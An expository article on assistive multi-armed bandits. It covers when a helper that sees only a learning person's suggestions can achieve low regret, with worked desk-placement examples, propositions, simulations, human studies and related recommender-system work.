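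The lower bound applies to the best possible pair, and most pairs do worse because the helper has to guess the rewards from the suggestions. But the helper only needs to know which arm is best, and Guo and colleagues note that ranking arms by how often a learner pulls them is much easier than estimating their rewards. The counting helper might therefore seem suitable for a learner too.

### When counting suggestions fails

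The pair is consistent if the person suggests the best arm most often and the helper always pulls the most frequent suggestion (Proposition 3). Once the best arm takes a permanent lead in the count, the helper pulls nothing else and the regret per round goes to zero. This already follows from Proposition 1 when the suggestions are independent, but Proposition 3 also covers people whose mistakes come in streaks. For example, the person may suggest the wall throughout every January, as long as they suggest the window most often in the long run.

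The condition can fail for a learner, as Proposition 4 proves using a greedy person and two arms. The average reward is known for one arm and unknown for the other. Chan and colleagues call this a one-and-a-half-arm bandit because there is nothing to learn about the first arm.

Suppose the known arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the unknown arm gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The person starts with a uniform prior over the unknown arm's success rate, so, like the greedy learner in the five-day example, they estimate it at $(g+1)/(n+2)$ after $g$ successes in $n$ trials. If the two arms look equally good, they suggest the unknown one. If the person has suggested both arms equally often, the helper pulls the one they suggested most recently.

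In round 1 the person suggests the unknown arm and the helper pulls it. The pull fails with probability 0.2, in which case the game continues as follows.

| Round | Person's estimate for the unknown arm | Suggestion | Suggestions so far (unknown, known) | Helper pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Unknown | 1, 0 | Unknown, which fails |
| 2 | 1/3 | Known | 1, 1 | Known |
| 3 | 1/3 | Known | 1, 2 | Known |
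| 4 | 1/3 | Known | 1, 3 | Known |

Pulling the known arm gives the person no new information about the unknown one, so their estimate stays at 1/3 and they keep suggesting the known arm. Each suggestion increases the known arm's lead in the count, so the helper keeps pulling it. From round 2 onwards, the pair loses 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 per round. Averaged over all cases, this single early failure adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the loss in every later round, so the pair is inconsistent.

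Chan and colleagues' proof has the same two steps. First they show that if the person suggests the known arm and the helper pulls it in the same round, both will keep doing so for the rest of the game. Then they show that such a round occurs with positive probability.

The helper doesn't cause this, because the same person would also get stuck alone. They give up on the unknown arm as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. If the arm's success rate is 0.8, the probability that this eventually happens is 0.2/0.8 = 25%, which includes the 20% chance that the first pull fails.

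With the counting helper, the probability is slightly lower, at about 21%. If the unknown arm begins with a success, it gains a lead in the count, and the helper keeps pulling it for a few rounds after the person stops believing it is the better arm. Those extra trials often change the person's mind. After a failure in round 1, the arm has no lead, so it doesn't get the extra trials.

The same helper can harm a person who explores, such as an epsilon-greedy learner with ε at 0.1. Alone, this person keeps trying both arms, finds out that the unknown one is better, and in the long run loses only 0.015 per round to random choices. With the counting helper, a failure in round 1 again makes them suggest the known arm in most rounds. They still suggest the unknown arm about once every 20 rounds, but by then the known arm usually has more suggestions, so the helper overrules these experiments as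 if they were mistakes, and the person learns nothing from them. The probability that the unknown arm fails in round 1 and the helper never pulls it again is about 17%, which makes the average loss over all runs at least 0.05 per round.

This also limits the guarantee in Proposition 3, which requires the person to suggest the best arm most often while the helper is choosing the arms. It isn't enough that they would have done so alone.

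### A helper who explores

The helper can remedy this by doing the exploring. Proposition 2 assumes a noisily greedy person, who is more likely to suggest the arm with the highest average reward so far than any other arm. Epsilon-greedy and purely greedy learners both fit this description.

The helper adapts Robbins's strategy of forced pulls. Each arm has a separate, infinite list of rounds that grows increasingly sparse. On the rounds in arm $k$'s list, the helper pulls arm $k$, whatever the person suggests. On all other rounds, it pulls the arm with the most suggestions so far. Unlike in Robbins's strategy, the person keeps track of the averages, and the helper learns about them only from the suggestions.

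The proof goes through four stages:

1. The helper pulls every arm infinitely often, so the average the person has experienced from each arm converges to its true average. This happens even if the person's suggestions are poor.
2. After some point, the best arm therefore always has the highest experienced average.
3. From then on, the person is more likely to suggest the best arm than any other. Another arm may have a large lead in the count by this time, but the lead is finite, and the best arm eventually overtakes it for good.
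4. After that, the helper pulls an inferior arm only on the rounds in that arm's list. These take up a shrinking share of all rounds, so the regret per round goes to zero.

The third stage requires the person's tendency to favour the leading arm to stay above some fixed positive amount. If it faded towards zero, random variation in the suggestions could keep changing which arm is ahead. A fixed ε below 1 is enough to prevent this. The first two stages require the person to weight old and new experiences equally, since an average of only the last few rewards never converges. The proposition therefore doesn't cover someone who plays win-stay-lose-shift, although a different helper can assist them very well.

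In the example with the known arm, the helper can pull the unknown arm in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The known arm doesn't need a list of rounds. After a failure in round 1, the person suggests the known arm in rounds 2, 3 and 4, but the helper pulls the unknown arm in round 4. If it succeeds, which has probability 0.8, the person's estimate returns to 1/2 and they suggest the unknown arm in round 5. The known arm still leads by 3 suggestions to 2, so the helper pulls it. In round 6 the person suggests the unknown arm again, which ties the count at 3, and the helper pulls the unknown arm because it is the latest suggestion.

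If the trial in round 4 also fails, more trials follow in rounds 9 and 16. The unknown arm succeeds more often than it fails, so after some point its successes will always outnumber its failures, and the person can't stay stuck.

This protection sacrifices little reward. If the unknown arm's success rate were really 0.3, each pull would lose 0.2 on average, and the 100 scheduled trials in the first 10,000 rounds would lose 20 in total, or 0.002 per round. The helper doesn't need to know which case it is in, estimate the gaps between the arms, or have an exact model of how the person learns.

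For the three desk layouts, we could schedule the window on the square-numbered rounds (1, 4, 9 and so on), the wall on the round after each of them, and the middle on the round after that. Over 10,000 days, the helper would ignore the person's suggestion on 298 days, which would lose the pair about 69 good days. Over a million days, they would lose about 699. They would also lose some good days while the person's averages settle. Regret per day shrinks towards zero, consistent with the proposition, but total regret grows much faster than the logarithm in Lai and Robbins's formula. Sparser lists would lose fewer good days in the long run, but a person with a mistaken impression of an arm would have to wait longer for the trial that corrects it.

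### Does the exploring have to continue?

A helper might run a few trials at the start and then follow the person's suggestions. In the known-arm example, if the helper pulls the unknown arm in each of the first ten rounds and then copies the greedy person, the probability that the person eventually gets stuck on the known arm falls from 25% to about 1.5%. If the unknown arm's success rate were 0.55, slightly better than the known arm's, the ten trials would reduce the probability only from 82% to 67%, although each round stuck on the known arm would lose less reward. No fixed number of trials makes the pair consistent.

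*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same thing happens when both arms are unknown. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, see the results of all earlier choices, and choose between two products. If everyone picks the product with the better average so far, the customers together behave like one greedy learner. It has long been easy to show that such a learner can get stuck if every early trial of the better arm fails, but such a run of failures quickly becomes very unlikely as the number of early trials grows.

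Banihashem and colleagues show that getting stuck is much more common than this. After $n$ initial trials of each arm, if the gap between the arms is smaller than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, the probability that nobody ever tries the better arm again is at least of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Quadrupling the initial trials only halves this lower bound. Their results also cover Bayesian learners like the person in the example, and people who are moderately optimistic or pessimistic about uncertain options.

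Planning a little way ahead doesn't guarantee that someone will settle on the better arm either. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models people who each make a short series of choices, plan the whole series as well as possible, and leave the results for the next person. They explore when it could improve their own later choices. But for any fixed series length, people have a positive probability of abandoning the better arm after a limited number of trials, and average regret per round doesn't go to zero. Banihashem and colleagues suggest that the next person could also be the same person returning later for another series. On this reading, the result applies to someone who plans their desk one week at a time, and they still need exploration from outside.

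*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) finds that greedy choice fails on almost all instances of several common kinds of bandit, but that it can succeed when the player sees information about the situation before each choice. If the weather and the day's work affect which place looks best, a month of varied days may lead the person to try every place without deliberately exploring. This works only if what they learn on one kind of day also helps them choose on other kinds.

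The length of the game matters too. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, point out that a player who explores loses reward throughout the game, while a greedy player loses a lot only if they get stuck. They study greedy players who score each arm as if they had already seen some imaginary trials of it. The person in the example behaves as if they had seen one success in two trials. If they had instead started with four successes in five, their first estimate would be 0.8, and they would give up on the unknown arm only when its failures outnumbered its successes by four. The probability of ever getting stuck when playing alone would fall from 25% to 0.4%.

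This optimism increases losses if the unknown arm is bad. If the arm's success rate is 0.3, the person would need 10 trials on average to give up on it, instead of 2.5, and would lose 2 instead of 0.5. Zhou and colleagues show how to choose the imaginary trials to balance these losses over a game of known length, and in their simulations these strategies match or beat Thompson sampling and other leading methods. So a helper who expects only a few dozen rounds with an optimistic person may do well just by copying the person's suggestions. Proposition 2's guarantee holds only in the long run, and it doesn't specify how long that takes.

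## Why a poor learner can be easy to help

Some people who learn badly are easier to help than people who learn well, because the helper can tell from their suggestions how each day went. The helper never sees a reward, so it depends on the person for everything it knows. A good learner still guarantees a good pair, because the helper can always copy the person's suggestions.

### Reading the reward from the suggestion

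Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who plays win-stay-lose-shift, staying put after a good day and picking at random among the other places after a bad one. Choosing among the three desk layouts without help, this person would in the long run spend 56% of days by the window, 28% against the wall and 16% in the middle of the room, because the time spent in each place is inversely proportional to the fraction of days there that are bad. They would lose 0.136 good days per day, or 1,360 over 10,000 days, and their regret would keep growing at that rate.

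If every reward is 0 or 1, the same person with a helper can do as well as the best possible player of an ordinary bandit (Proposition 5). The helper knows where it put the desk yesterday. The person suggests that place again if yesterday was good and a different place if it was bad, so the helper can work out yesterday's reward from the suggestion. Before each pull, the helper therefore knows every earlier pull and reward, which is all an ordinary player knows. It can then use any strategy an ordinary player could, including the best one.

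Suppose the helper runs UCB1, starting with one day in each place. Only the person sees the last column of the table.

| Day | Person suggests | Helper infers that yesterday was | Helper puts the desk | How the day goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Middle | | By the window | Bad |
| 2 | Middle | Bad | Against the wall | Good |
| 3 | Wall | Good | In the middle | Bad |
| 4 | Window | Bad | Against the wall | Good |
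| 5 | Wall | Good | Against the wall | Bad |
| 6 | Middle | Bad | By the window | |

The helper checks only whether the place the person names matches yesterday's. By day 6 it has inferred two good days out of three by the wall, and one bad day each by the window and in the middle. UCB1 scores the wall at 1.70 and the other two at 1.79, so the helper goes back to the window, the first of the tied places on its list. The greedy learner never went back after one bad day there. UCB1's guarantee of losing at most about 519 good days over 10,000 days now applies to the person and helper together, and a better strategy would lose far fewer.

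According to the survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), win-stay-lose-shift never stops trying both arms, so its results would eventually show which is better. A person following this rule acts only on the latest result, but the helper remembers the earlier ones too. In the survey's numerical tests, using a similar rule for only the first $2\sqrt{T}$ of $T$ rounds and then switching to a greedy rule worked surprisingly well.

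The suggestions don't have to make sense as choices. Someone choosing between the window and the wall could suggest the wall after every good day and the window after every bad one. Alone, they would spend two-thirds of their days against the wall, which is worse than tossing a coin, but with a helper who knows what each suggestion means, they would do as well as anyone.

The method still works if the person occasionally lapses. If they break the win-stay-lose-shift rule on 10% of days, whether the day was good or bad, the helper will record about 74% good days by the window, 58% against the wall and 34% in the middle. The order is still right, but the gaps are smaller than the true ones, so the helper needs more trials.

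The restriction to rewards of 0 or 1 matters more. Suppose each day gets a score out of 10, and the person stays after any score above 5. One place scores 6 every day, and another scores 10 on 80% of days and 0 on the rest. The second place averages 2 points a day more, but the person always stays in the first and sometimes leaves the second, so a helper who reads the suggestions as before will choose the first.

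The habit that makes this person easy to help also makes them easy to beat. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) studies repeated games like rock-paper-scissors in which one player knows the rules and the other sees neither the rules nor the results. Suppose the informed player repeats an action after a win or a tie, and moves to the next action in a fixed order after a loss. They play rock, the uninformed player happens to play paper, and they switch to paper. The uninformed player can now tell that paper beats rock. If the informed player then switches to scissors after facing scissors, and back to rock after facing rock, the uninformed player has a winning reply to every action and knows which action comes next. Blum and Dutz prove that an uninformed player can win nearly every round against such an opponent, as long as every action beats some other action and loses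 to some other. They also cite evidence that people play rock-paper-scissors roughly like this, so both the help and the risk could apply to real people.

### How much the person has to convey

Chan and colleagues use mutual information to put a number on how much the suggestions reveal. We start with entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If $X$ takes each possible value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

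$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among $K$ equally likely options has an entropy of $\log_2 K$ bits. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the average amount by which seeing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y).$$

Suppose two places are equally likely to be the better one, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If an informed person names the better place 95% of the time, one suggestion leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty and so provides 0.71 bits of information. From a win-stay-lose-shift person's suggestion, the helper can infer exactly how yesterday went, but one day is weak evidence about a place. If all success rates are equally likely at the start, a good first day by the window raises the probability that the window is better only from 1/2 to 2/3, which provides 0.08 bits of information. So even a perfectly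 communicative learner takes much longer to help than someone who already knows what they like.

Proposition 6 gives a minimum that every successful pair must reach. Let $k^*$ be the best arm, with every arm equally likely to be the best at the start, and let $f$ be an upper limit on the probability that the helper pulls an inferior arm in round $t$. Then

$$I(k^*; h_1, \dots, h_t) \geq (1-f)\log_2 K - 1.$$

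The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors to uncertainty. Anyone who knows which arm the helper pulled can identify the best arm by asking at most two questions. The first is whether the helper pulled the best arm, and the answer carries at most 1 bit. If it didn't, the second is which of the other $K-1$ arms is best. That answer carries at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits, but it is needed with probability at most $f$. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most $1 + f\log_2(K-1)$ bits. The suggestions must have supplied the rest of the original $\log_2 K$ bits, and rounding $K-1$ up to $K$ gives the formula.

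Proposition 6 allows a full bit for the first question, but if the helper is wrong 10% of the time, the answer carries only 0.47 bits. The table shows the minimum for a 10% error rate, first from Proposition 6 and then using 0.47 bits.

| Arms | Uncertainty at the start | Minimum from Proposition 6 | Minimum with the exact figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | −0.1 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.8 bits | 1.37 bits |
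| 16 | 4 bits | 2.6 bits | 3.14 bits |

For two arms, the formula reduces to $-f$. Mutual information is never negative, so the proposition rules nothing out, and someone who suggests places at random would satisfy it. With four arms, it also rules nothing out if the helper is allowed to be wrong half the time.

Corollary 7 applies the same minimum to the person's experience. A learner's suggestions can depend on which arm is best only through the pulls and rewards the learner has seen, so the suggestions must carry at least as much information about those pulls and rewards as about the best arm. Someone who has never sat by the window has nothing to pass on about it, so the helper has to arrange for them to try it. Chan and colleagues conclude that a helper that only pulls its current best guess can't achieve logarithmic regret.

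This is a necessary condition, and it leaves open whether people who convey more are in practice easier to help.

### Training a helper

Chan and colleagues used simulations to look for an answer. The best helper is hard to calculate because it has to track both what the person might currently believe and how good the arms might be. Chan later wrote in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that the helper needs a probability distribution over the person's own probability distributions, which the standard methods of the time handled very slowly.

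They trained a recurrent neural network instead, which carries a summary of earlier rounds forward. In each round, the network received its own previous pull and the person's new suggestion, and produced a probability for each arm. It played 100 batches of 5,000 simulated games, and after each batch a policy-gradient algorithm made choices that had led to high rewards more likely. The training program could use the rewards because it had generated them, but the network never received them. For some of the helpers, Chan also ran a slower conventional solver for hours and confirmed that the network had found the best strategy.

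Each game had four arms and 50 rounds, with every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The best of four such arms succeeds 80% of the time on average, so a player who always pulled it would average 40 successes, and one who picked at random would average 25.

The helper cut the win-stay-lose-shift person's average regret by about half, from a little over 7 to 3.5. The best player without a helper, who used the Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2. By Proposition 5, a perfect helper would have closed the remaining gap, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. For the same reason, the helper raised the Gittins player's regret to about 3.9, more than that of the much weaker learner with the helper, although it could have avoided this increase by copying the player.

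They then measured, for a dozen strategies, how much the first five suggestions revealed about the best arm. The correlation between this information and regret with a helper was −0.82, so strategies that revealed more tended to have less regret. To get a wider range, they had varied the randomness of two strategies. For epsilon-greedy, they tried values of ε from 0 to 0.1. For Thompson sampling, they averaged several draws for each arm instead of taking one, which makes the choice more predictable. The more predictable versions of both strategies tended to be easier to help.

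A correlation across a dozen strategies, most of them variants of the same two, is moderate evidence. It also doesn't fully separate communicating well from playing well, since the Gittins player does both. The win-stay-lose-shift player is more convincing because they communicate well but play poorly alone.

### Helping with the wrong model

Each of these helpers trained with the kind of person it later helped. Chan and colleagues also tested each helper with every other kind of person. The table gives the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with the person playing alone. Each column is a helper trained with one kind of person. UCL is the upper-credible-limit strategy, a noisy version of UCB.

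| Actual person | Informed-person helper | Gittins helper | UCL helper | Thompson helper | Win-stay-lose-shift helper | Epsilon-greedy helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | −3.95 | −0.11 | −2.20 | −2.18 | −0.60 | 2.13 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −1.97 | −2.21 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3.75 | 0.94 |
| Thompson sampling | −0.19 | −1.53 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| UCL | 1.28 | 0.74 | 2.43 | 2.51 | −1.19 | 1.76 |
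| Gittins index | −1.50 | −0.71 | −0.85 | −0.77 | −0.28 | −1.09 |
| Informed | 1.46 | −3.09 | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 0.24 |

A helper who assumes that the person is informed harms every learner except the UCL player. The epsilon-greedy learner loses nearly 4 successes, probably in part because the helper overrules their experiments. The win-stay-lose-shift person has a regret of about 9, compared with 3.5 when the helper models them correctly. The UCL player is probably not harmed because they explore a lot on their own and choose very noisily, so a helper who mainly filters out noise still helps them somewhat.

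Chan and colleagues say that modelling a person as a learner, even the wrong kind of learner, generally works better than assuming they are informed. This holds for 16 of the 20 combinations of a learner and a wrong model of learning. Three of the four exceptions involve the Gittins helper, which did worse than the informed-person helper with the win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson and UCL players. The fourth is the win-stay-lose-shift helper with the UCL player. They also write that the Gittins helper hurts performance "across the board", but it raised the UCL player's reward by 0.74. Its other results were poor. Copying people's suggestions would have left their reward unchanged, so this helper must have been overruling people because it misread their suggestions.

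The epsilon-greedy helper is the safest choice when the kind of learner is unknown. It improved the results of all four suboptimal learners and harmed only the Gittins player, whose results none of the six helpers improved. If the five kinds of learner are equally common, it adds 0.81 successes on average, while the informed-person helper loses 1.27. It also helps an informed person slightly, which is reassuring because in the earlier five-day example a greedy model led the observer to badly wrong conclusions about someone who knew what they liked. However, the epsilon-greedy learner gains only from the helper that trained with them.

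### When the person's choice counts

In the standard version of the game, a suggestion affects the reward only if the helper follows it. Chan and colleagues also tried two versions in which the helper can learn about the person only by letting them pull an arm.

In the turn-taking version, the person and the helper alternate, so the helper has to act in the early rounds, when it has almost no information, and the person has to act in the late rounds, when their random choices only reduce the reward. In the preemptive version, the helper decides at the start of each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person choose.

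Win-stay-lose-shift is less useful in both versions. The helper learns that yesterday was a bad window day only when the person moves the desk to the wall or the middle and spends the day there, which loses 0.35 good days on average. Since a fifth of window days are bad, finding out whether a window day was good loses about 0.07 good days on average. In the standard version, the helper gets the same information without losing any good days. The helpers still reduced the regret of epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and UCL players in both versions, and more predictable players were again easier to help.

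The preemptive version also makes the helper's strategy easy to see, because in each round it either acts or watches. With an epsilon-greedy learner, the trained helper went through three phases that nobody had programmed. It first pulled all the arms about equally often, so that the person could estimate the value of each. Then it watched what the person chose. For the remaining rounds, it pulled the arm it had identified as the best. With an informed person, it skipped the first phase, since the person had nothing to find out.

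### A learner with a bias

The simulated learners so far may choose badly, but they judge each reward correctly. In the variant by Koller and colleagues, where the helper sees what kind of outcome occurred but not its value, the person misjudges the rewards too. With the parameters in their simulation, a gain of 4 feels like 2 and a gain of 1 feels like 1, and losses count double. A 30% chance of gaining 4 is worth 1.2 on average but feels like 0.6, so the person would rather have a certain gain of 1. (The model also distorts probabilities, which this example leaves out.)

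The helper applies the same distortions to possible outcome values and looks for the values that would explain as many of the person's past choices as possible. It then removes the distortion from those values and pulls the arm with the highest average. When the risky arm was better, the helper closed only about 12% of the gap between the person alone and an unbiased player (p = 0.058), and when the safe arm was better, it did statistically significant harm. These are weak results for a helper that knew the exact form and strength of the bias, which nobody would know about a real person.

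Koller and colleagues point out that a helper in the original version of the game would only learn to reproduce the bias. That is a fair criticism if the person's caution is a mistake. But a gain of 4 may be worth only twice as much to that person as a gain of 1, in which case their choices were right and a helper who corrects them is overriding a preference. The person would make the same choices in both cases, so the helper can't tell from the choices alone whether the caution is a mistake.

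### How people respond to suggestions

In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) recruited 52 people online to play a game with six slot machines, 30 pulls and payouts from 0 to 4. People played alone and with each of four computer agents. In every assisted round, the person named a machine, saw which one the agent would pick, and then pulled whichever they liked.

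This reverses the roles in the assistive bandit, because the agent can see the payouts and the person makes the final choice. It therefore can't test Proposition 5, but it tests the related idea that a better player isn't necessarily a better partner.

Two of the agents were epsilon-greedy, with ε at 0.1 and 0.9. A third used UCB1, and the fourth used a "horizon-aware" version of UCB1, whose bonus for neglected machines shrinks steadily to zero by the last pull, when there is no longer any point in exploring. Alone, the horizon-aware agent had an average regret of 22, UCB1 and the human players had 23, and the epsilon-greedy agents had 36 and 40.

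People improved on their own average only with the horizon-aware agent, and together they did better than that agent did alone. UCB1 scored only 1 point lower than the horizon-aware agent when each worked alone, but people scored 6 points lower with UCB1 than with the horizon-aware agent. The 0.1-greedy agent scored 13 points lower than UCB1 when each worked alone, but people did about as well with either. An agent's own score was therefore a poor guide to how much it would help. The samples are small, though, and the clearest statistical result is the least surprising one, that people did better with the horizon-aware agent than with the agent that picks at random 90% of the time.

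People immediately switched to the agent's choice in only about 4% of the cases where it differed from theirs, or roughly once per game. The agents affected later choices instead. Pandya and colleagues found that people playing alone took 5.4 pulls on average to try the machine the horizon-aware agent would have suggested, while people who saw its suggestions took fewer than 2. For the 0.1-greedy agent, the delay was about 2.5 pulls with or without its suggestions on the screen, so it mostly suggested machines that people were about to try anyway.

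Pandya and colleagues also sorted the players by hand into two groups: 21 who tried nearly every machine early on and then settled on one or two, and 31 who kept spreading their pulls across the machines. In the first group, 57% got their best score with the horizon-aware agent, which explores in much the same way, and the group's average regret with it fell to 16. In the second group, 39% did best with the 0.1-greedy agent and only 16% with the horizon-aware one. Pandya and colleagues suggest that people do better with agents that resemble them. The evidence for this is weak, because a best score over 30 pulls depends a lot on luck, and the second group's average regret was about the same with either agent.

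The 4% figure may be the most useful result for someone designing a helper. Chan and colleagues' helper can put the desk by the window whatever the person says, and Proposition 2 relies on this power to arrange trials. A helper that can only advise might have to repeat its advice for several days before the person tries the window. But the experiment doesn't show how people would react if a helper overruled them, or whether they would keep making honest suggestions afterwards.

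A system can also limit the options and let the person choose among those that remain. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested this with 1,600 participants in a game about a spreading fire. An adjustable setting controlled how much freedom the system left them. At the best settings, people using the system scored higher than both the average person alone and the AI agent alone. The experiment was much larger than Pandya and colleagues', but the players' goal was a known score, so the system had no preferences to learn.

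### Chan's criticism of the paper

In a later review of his own work, Chan says the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and that an application to real human data, even in a toy problem, would have been more valuable than several of the theorems and experiments. The paper presents it as surprising that a bad learner can make a good partner, but he now finds this obvious, since in any cooperative game it can be useful to inform your partner instead of making the best move. He considers the main contribution to be Proposition 4, which concerns the harm from treating a learner as informed.

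Proposition 5 is obvious once someone points out that the reward can be worked out from the suggestion and the previous pull. It is harder to guess in advance that a helper trained with the best learner would be among the worst at helping the others. But the results with mismatched helpers depend on five artificial strategies, and the paper gives no evidence about which of them, if any, resembles how a real person behaves.

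The simplicity was partly a response to rejection. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan describes an earlier version that also covered environments that change with the person's actions. Reviewers objected that most of its experiments used bandits anyway and asked what the practical lessons were, so he and his colleagues cut everything except the bandits and added the theorems. He now thinks the cuts removed most of what made the idea interesting. He also writes that nobody in AI safety has really built on the paper, mainly because models of this kind proved too hard to apply to large systems.

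Researchers in robotics have supplied some of the human data. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) studies people learning to steer a robot by remote control. Its method assumes that they act almost optimally given their current understanding of the robot, estimates from their practice sessions how that understanding changes, and then chooses the robot's actions to speed up the learning. In a study with a real robot arm, the method helped people become better operators. The researchers already knew how the arm moves, so they could tell when someone had it wrong, whereas a helper at the desk has no known answer to check the person's understanding against.

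## Recommenders whose users are learning too

The helper in the assistive bandit can choose where to put the desk, but a film or music service can only make recommendations, which the user may turn down. A user who turns down a film learns nothing about it, so a mistaken first impression is harder to correct than it is for the helper, which can schedule another day by the window.

### Yes or no

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a system with this limitation. In each round the system offers one of $K$ arms, and the user sees the arm's reward only if they accept. The system observes only whether the user accepts. Its goal is to identify the best arm with probability at least $1-\delta$, using as few offers as possible. This objective is called best-arm identification and, unlike regret, doesn't count the rewards collected along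 the way.

The user keeps a confidence interval for each arm, a range that probably contains its true average. After $n$ acceptances in total, $n_i$ of them for arm $i$, the basic version of the interval is

$$\hat\mu_i \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha \ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average reward so far and $\alpha$ measures how willing the user is to explore. The user rejects an arm only if its whole interval lies below another arm's.

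If $\alpha = 1$ and someone has had 50 days by the window, 80% of them good, and 50 in the middle of the room, 30% of them good, the intervals are 0.80 ± 0.43 and 0.30 ± 0.43. They overlap, so the person would still accept another day in the middle. After 500 days in each place with the same averages, the margin is only 0.17, so the intervals no longer overlap and the person would refuse.

A yes therefore shows only that the arm isn't clearly worse than the others. A no is stronger evidence, but an early no can be a mistake. After $n$ acceptances, the chance that a given interval misses the true average is at most about $2/n^\alpha$. The system can't ask the user to be more careful, so it has to wait until $n$ is large enough. To bring the total chance of error across $K$ arms down to $\delta$, it needs about

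$$n = \left(\frac{2K}{\delta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

acceptances before it can trust a rejection.

The algorithm has two phases. In the first, the system collects these acceptances. After an opening sweep through the arms, it offers one arm until the user rejects it, then moves to the next, and starts a new round once the user has rejected them all. This causes few rejections, because a round can't end until the user rejects even the arm that looked best at its start. That happens only if the highest average has fallen, and it can't keep falling for long. In the second phase, the system offers the arm with the fewest acceptances, discards an arm the first time the user rejects it, and gives the last arm left as its answer.

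For the three desk layouts with $\alpha = 1$, the first phase takes 120 acceptances if the system may be wrong 5% of the time, and 6,000 if it may be wrong 0.1% of the time. A system that saw the rewards would need only about 2.3 times as many trials for the stricter target, because the number grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$ in ordinary best-arm identification. Yao and colleagues prove that the larger increase is essentially unavoidable. With fewer than roughly $(1/\delta)^{1/\alpha}$ acceptances, some pairs of problems with different best arms produce identical answers too often for any algorithm to tell them apart reliably.

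The number of acceptances depends heavily on the user. With $\alpha = 2$, it falls from 120 to 11, though the second phase takes longer because wider intervals take longer to separate. With $\alpha = 1/2$, it rises to 14,400. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the user becomes the greedy learner from earlier sections, who could refuse the window forever after one bad day there.

In simulations with 100 arms and $\alpha = 1$, the system needed an average of 10,449 offers when it was allowed to fail in 10% of runs. At 2% it needed only slightly more, 11,528, because the longer first phase left less for the second to do. The average then rose much faster, to 20,344 offers at 1% and 40,246 at 0.5%. The algorithm found the best arm in nearly every run, even at the 10% setting, so it was probably more cautious than these problems required. A leading method for ordinary best-arm identification, which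 treated the answers as if they were independent rewards, succeeded only 93% of the time when the target was 99%.

Ten thousand offers is a lot to make to one person. Yao and colleagues suggest treating each arm as a category of items, which makes the repetition more plausible but assumes the system already has the right categories.

### Learning through features

*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the same team's sequel, models a user who can learn about some items from experience with others. It describes each item by a list $a$ of $d$ numbers, and the user's taste by a list of weights $\theta_*$. The item's average reward is the weighted sum $\theta_*^\top a$. In each round of this dueling bandit, the system offers two items, and the user picks one using their current estimate $\theta_t$ of their own taste. The user then sees that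 item's reward and updates the estimate.

The model doesn't specify how the user learns, but it limits how wrong they can be. A matrix $V_t = V_0 + \sum_{s<t} a_s a_s^\top$ records their experience, where $V_0$ is what they knew at the start and $a_s$ is the item they chose in round $s$. With high probability,

$$\sqrt{(\theta_* - \theta_t)^\top V_t\, (\theta_* - \theta_t)} \;\leq\; C\, t^{\gamma_1},$$

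where $C$ doesn't grow with $t$. The matrix ensures that the user is most accurate about the kinds of item they have tried most. With one feature and items of size 1, $V_t$ is about $t$, so the error is at most $C t^{\gamma_1 - 1/2}$. After 10,000 choices, that is $C/100$ if $\gamma_1$ is close to zero, which is how fast an ordinary average improves. If $\gamma_1$ is 1/4, it is only $C/10$, and at 1/2 the user need not improve at all.

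The user picks the item with the higher score

$$\theta_t^\top a + \beta_t \sqrt{a^\top V_t^{-1} a}.$$

The square root is large for items unlike those the user has tried. $\beta_t$ is positive for a curious user and negative for a cautious one. It can differ between the two items and change from round to round, as long as its size stays below a constant times $t^{\gamma_2}$. So $\gamma_1$ describes how slowly the user learns, and $\gamma_2$ describes how strongly curiosity or caution can affect their choices. Both must be below 1/2.

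If the user already knows their taste, the system can learn it by keeping an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that contains every $\theta_*$ still possible. It offers two opposite items, $g$ and $-g$. If the user picks $g$, then $\theta_*^\top g$ is positive, so the system discards the half of the ellipsoid where it is negative and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. It chooses $g$ from the plane of the two longest axes, where it is most uncertain, so that the cut passes through the centre. The ellipsoid becomes long and thin, and its longest axis points along the user's taste. The guaranteed error falls below 0.01 after about 320 questions with five features, or 1,320 with ten.

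A learning user may pick the wrong item, so the full algorithm first checks whether an answer would be reliable enough to use. For the first $T_0$ rounds it does the following:

1. It finds the most useful direction $g$, as before, and a pair of items that differ in that direction.
2. It calculates how far the user's uncertainty could shift the answer, as a share of the ellipsoid's half-width in that direction.
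3. If that share is at most $1/(kd)$, where $k$ is a fixed number above 1, it offers the pair and cuts the ellipsoid, leaving a margin for error.
4. Otherwise it leaves the ellipsoid alone and offers a pair that will give the user experience they lack.

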